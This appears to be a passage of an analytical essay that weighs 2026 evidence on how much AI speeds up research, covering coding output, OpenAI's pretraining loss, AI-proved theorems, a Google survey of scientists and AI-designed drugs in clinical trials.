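Anthropic's engineers were adding about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Tom's Hardware also reports Anthropic's results from a recurring test in which each new model tries to make some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Even with such a large improvement, a researcher who spends a twentieth of the week optimizing training code would save at most that twentieth.

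Ordinary software development gives some idea of how much activity turns into results. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* Downloads did not rise to match. People still have to decide what to build, check that it works and persuade others to use it.

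If the two figures describe the same programmers, activity rose 2.8-fold and releases 1.3-fold, so releases grew with roughly the fourth root of activity (ln 1.3 / ln 2.8 is about 0.25). At that rate, an eightfold rise in code would produce about 1.7 times as many results. The relation may not hold inside an AI company, but an eightfold rise in code could be compatible with only a doubling of progress.

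### OpenAI's pretraining record

A second measurement comes from OpenAI's models. A language model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pretraining, and then learns to solve problems through reinforcement learning. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Pachocki hopes AI companies will adopt loss as a shared measure for safety standards.

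overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives some of the values. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next piece of code a probability of 37%, and the mathematical model gave it 47%.

METR fitted two straight lines to the losses, leaving out one internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Standard scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as companies add computing power and data, would have suggested a slowdown.

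OpenAI's research may not have become seven times as fast. The loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, more than the slow line would produce in three and a half years, so OpenAI's pretraining must have made little progress between GPT-4 and early 2026. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI struggled for two years to train larger base models, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 in similar terms. The loss fell from 0.99 in 2022 to 0.76 in 2026, an average of nearly 0.06 a year, and the recent rate is about 2.7 times that.

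Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in reply to Pachocki and noted that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. A company can therefore make great progress without reducing loss.

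The reverse seems to have happened in 2026. OpenAI's loss fell steeply, but neither the Epoch index nor METR's own index of model ability showed a matching break. On 5 December METR hypothesized that this was because models differ in how much they gain from writing out more text before they answer, which loss doesn't measure (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). Until someone tests this hypothesis, the capability indices are the better guide to how fast OpenAI's finished models are improving, and they show much less acceleration than the loss does.

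The loss can't keep falling at this rate for long. Falling by 0.156 a year from 0.76, it would reach zero in about five years. A model with zero loss would predict unfamiliar code perfectly, which is impossible because programmers make arbitrary choices.

### Choosing experiments

AI could speed up research by getting more out of each experiment, which would help most where experiments are the bottleneck. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this on eight open-ended AI research problems. Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them, so the test isolated the choice of what to try.

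For each problem, Jaffe and Sherburn compared Opus 5.5 with the best attempt by any of 24 recruited experts. The model was 2.3 times as efficient, needing about 43% as much computing power for the same result. The best models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. On that trend, the best models in December would have needed about three times as much computing power as the experts.

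In Cotra's simple model, where progress rises with the square root of experimental computing power, a 2.3-fold gain in efficiency would raise the pace by about half, a substantial part of a doubling. But eight problems are a small sample, and recruited experts don't have the months of familiarity that a company's researchers have with their own projects. A model may also be better at choosing the next experiment on a problem it has been given than at choosing which problem to work on.

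### A result that forecasters had nearly ruled out

METR's estimate surprised even people who expected fast progress. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher on AI risk, had expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, read METR's figures as a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI (80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, or 2^0.8). Less than three months earlier, the probability of such an acceleration by November 2026 was under 4% in the group's model, even with the settings of its most aggressive forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo.

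Lifland and colleagues then changed their forecasts, and all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Simple extrapolations of different trends gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

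Lifland and his colleagues name METR's report as the largest single reason for the change, so the new forecasts depend heavily on the accuracy of that measurement. Suppose METR's method would report a speed-up this large 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. Someone who gave the speed-up a 4% chance before seeing the report should then raise that to only 25%. Lifland's team moved much further because they decided that their model had been wrong. They may well be right, since its predictions had been too low. But if nostalgebraist is right that reasoning training caused most of the speed-up, much of the reason for the new dates disappears.

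### Proofs and calculations

Few people dispute that AI changed mathematics in 2026. Mathematicians need no laboratory, and a computer can check a formal proof line by line. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The exact value of the matrix multiplication exponent was also found that month.

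On 23 November, first Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a question in theoretical computer science that had been open since the late 1970s. The question concerns two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both are sums of very many terms, but the minus signs give the determinant a structure that lets a computer calculate it quickly. The proofs show that the permanent has no such shortcut. The number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it must eventually outgrow every fixed power of the table's size.

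Both proofs came with versions for the proof checker Lean, as Aaronson writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called the result "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year". The two companies also duplicated work, since they released proofs of the same theorem on the same day.

In theoretical physics, Chandra and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations for *TheoPhysEval*. A typical calculation would take a world expert about a day or less. The model got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 each. Several of its answers had at first looked wrong because the human solutions contained errors. But the problems were well defined, and physicists also spend time deciding what to calculate and whether the answer describes anything real.

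### A higher rate or a backlog

Before 2026, mathematicians had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in 25 years. Two more were solved between September and November 2026. That is about a 200-fold acceleration, but it is not a credible measure of how fast mathematics is advancing. Only six problems had been left on the list, and at two every three months, all six would be solved in nine months.

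A new tool can cause this kind of burst by clearing old problems. Suppose 200 open problems are within reach of the latest AI, and each year it solves half of those that remain. In one case, mathematicians pose 10 new problems of similar difficulty every year and the AI doesn't improve. In the other, the AI also improves enough to bring 100 harder problems within reach each year.

| Year | Solved, if AI stays the same | Solved, if AI keeps improving |
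|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 55 | 105 |
| 3 | 33 | 108 |
| 4 | 21 | 109 |
| 5 | 16 | 109 |

The first year is the same in both cases. In the first case, the rate then falls towards 10 a year, which is the number of new problems that appear each year. In the second, it stays above 100 a year for as long as the AI improves and harder problems remain.

The 2026 results fit the second case better so far, because the problems became harder as the year went on. By summer AI had not solved any of the open problems that Epoch AI's mathematicians ranked as major advances or breakthroughs, but by autumn it had helped with one of each. If AI were only clearing the easy part of a backlog, it would have moved towards less important problems or slowed down. But the record covers well under a year, and nearly all the famous results answer questions that people posed decades ago. The high rate can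 last only if somebody keeps finding questions as good as Riemann's. This may happen, since proofs often suggest new questions, but we can't tell from a count of solved problems.

The same doubt applies to OpenAI's pretraining. gw attributes the fast fall in loss to two years of accumulated ideas and unused computing power, and expects it to slow once OpenAI has used them up.

### Laboratories with a queue of ideas

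Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech published a study of AI in science in 2026. They examined 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models and 2,690 specialised scientific models, and surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. Those surveyed said AI saved them about seven hours a week, according to an interview with Mihai Codreanu, the Google economist who co-led the study, reported in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026).

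Of the researchers who saved time, 88% spent more than a tenth of it checking the AI's work, and nearly half spent more than a quarter. If someone who works 45 hours a week saves seven hours but spends a quarter of them on checking, the net saving is about five hours. The same work then takes 40 hours, which makes the researcher about 13% faster. This is far less than the tenfold gain that Cotra infers at Anthropic. The true gain could be even smaller, because people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them, and Google sells the tool.

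In the same survey, 44% of the researchers said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of their work within two years, and 41% said they had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Nearly a quarter named physical experiments or data collection as their constraint, including about a third of those in engineering and the physical sciences.

When a laboratory already has more ideas than it can test, generating more of them doesn't lead to more discoveries. For example, a laboratory that can test 10 ideas a year, of which one in ten works, makes one discovery a year. If AI doubles the number of new ideas from 12 to 24 a year, the laboratory still makes one discovery, and its backlog grows by 14 ideas a year instead of 2. AI helps only if it picks better ideas to test. If one in five works, the laboratory makes two discoveries a year with the same equipment.

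Whether AI does this for laboratory scientists is unknown. Codreanu told Gamble that the study did not look at the quality of the hypotheses, but he suspects that many are worth testing and is hopeful that AI can rank them. *TasteVal* is encouraging, but it covers AI research, where experiments run on a computer and the model can learn from the results within hours.

Codreanu expects the fastest gains in fields where researchers can test a hypothesis by computer. In other fields, researchers have to run an experiment to check the AI's prediction. Most respondents in the survey thought AI was making their field more ambitious, but about half said that it encouraged safer projects in their own work.

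### Drugs and clinical trials

No drug that its makers describe as discovered by AI had reached the market by August 2026, according to the AI newsletter Transformer, although investors and companies put more than $70 billion into AI for the life sciences between 2020 and 2024. This is weaker evidence against AI than it sounds, because drugs usually take more than ten years to develop. Even a perfectly designed drug would probably not be on sale yet if a company had designed it with AI in 2021.

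The AI-designed drugs that are furthest along have taken longer to test than to design. Insilico Medicine took about 18 months to find a target and design rentosertib, a treatment for a fatal scarring of the lungs, and chose its candidate in early 2021. It took more than three years after that to get results from a trial that measured whether the drug worked. In that 12-week trial of 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost 20. The result is promising, but Insilico needs a larger and longer trial to win approval.

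Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) tallied the trial results of AI-discovered drugs up to the end of 2023. Of the 24 that had completed phase I, which mainly tests safety, 21 succeeded, compared with about half across the industry. Of the 10 that had completed phase II, which tests whether a drug works, 4 succeeded, which is close to the usual rate. Historically, about 8% of drugs that enter phase I reach the market. If AI raised the phase I success rate to 21 in 24 and changed nothing else, about 13% would. The same number of attempts would then produce many more drugs, but each would still take as long to test. The samples are small, and AI companies often began with well-studied biological targets, which are less risky.

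Amodei expects better drugs to need smaller trials. The statistics support this up to a point, since the number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect. Suppose a cancer trial needs 1,000 patients, enrols 50 a month and then follows the last of them for five years, taking 80 months in all. A drug with twice the effect needs 250 patients, which saves 15 months of enrolment, but the trial still takes 65 months because the follow-up is just as long.

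Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development, points out in *Transformer* that if a treatment is supposed to keep patients free of cancer for five years, researchers have to wait five years to find out whether it does. She wants more and faster early trials in people, while Amodei wants regulators to demand less of drugs that clearly work. Both would like to replace long waits with a biomarker, such as a substance in the blood that predicts survival. AI might help find one, but researchers would have to validate it with data from trials that run at today's speed.

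AI has already made some of the earlier steps much faster. In 2021 DeepMind released AlphaFold's predicted structures for nearly all human proteins, but researchers have no comparable data on how a tumour spreads. *Transformer* also warns against crediting AI with too much. In 2026 enthusiasts described Moderna's cancer vaccine as an AI discovery, but its first trial began before ChatGPT existed. Moderna did, however, use older kinds of machine learning.

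### Could AI slow science down?

In the 2025 essay *Could AI slow science?*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI may widen the gap between how much scientists produce and how much progress they make. The number of papers published each year rose 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by the measures they trust, stayed level or slowed. They compare adding AI to science to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the delay.

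They name several bottlenecks. Scientists can read only so many papers, so when many new ones appear, they turn to work that is already famous. Universities reward publications, which AI makes easier to produce. Most scientists are also poor programmers, and reviewers seldom look at code. Machine learning had already led to errors in more than 600 papers across 30 fields before chatbots became common. Finally, when a model predicts well, researchers can lose the incentive to replace a wrong theory.

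A toll booth explains why adding lanes doesn't speed up traffic, but not why it would slow traffic down. For extra papers to slow research, they have to use up something scarce, and the best candidate is scientists' attention. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers a year, ten of which matter, and a scientist reads 100 at random. On average, one of them matters. If AI doubles the number of papers without adding any that matter, the scientist finds one every two years. This loss disappears if AI can also pick out the papers worth reading, and the essay describes projects that use AI to find errors in published work.

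One critic replied that the essay describes AI much like the language models of July 2025, whereas the company leaders it responds to were talking about far more capable systems. The critic's reasoning is fair, and events have partly supported it. In 2026, AI proved theorems that people had failed to prove for decades, which goes beyond helping researchers write papers faster. Formal proofs also remove one of the bottlenecks, because a program checks the result.

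Some of the essay's evidence has also weakened since it was published. It cites a decline in disruptive papers, but most of that decline seems to come from gaps in the data. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that discoveries are becoming much harder to make, because they think new tools and fields keep supplying easy ones. If they are wrong, progress per paper would have fallen even with ideal institutions, and more research effort from AI would help.

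The Google survey fits their argument well for laboratory science. Researchers have more ideas than they can test, spend much of their saved time on checking, and often choose safer projects. This is evidence of a bottleneck, but it doesn't show that any field is slowing down, because nobody has measured whether scientists are making fewer discoveries than before.

### Results that people have yet to absorb

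None of these measurements captures how fast understanding grows. METR's index tracks test scores, loss tracks how well a model predicts, and the Google survey counted hours. Proofs don't measure understanding either, because Lean can confirm that every step of a proof is valid before any mathematician understands why the theorem is true.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that people who rely on AI may skip work that would have helped them understand a subject. A researcher who gets a correct calculation for $3 misses the day of struggling with the problem that might have suggested the next problem to work on. On the other hand, the physicists whose errors GPT-6 Astra found now better understand the problems they were working on.

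One could judge whether people understand a result by what they do with it, for example whether they explain it more simply, teach it or use its method on a different problem. OpenAI's fast method for multiplying matrices did well by that standard, because computer scientists were reworking it and finding its limits within weeks. But nobody systematically records such cases, whether the discovery was made by AI or by people.
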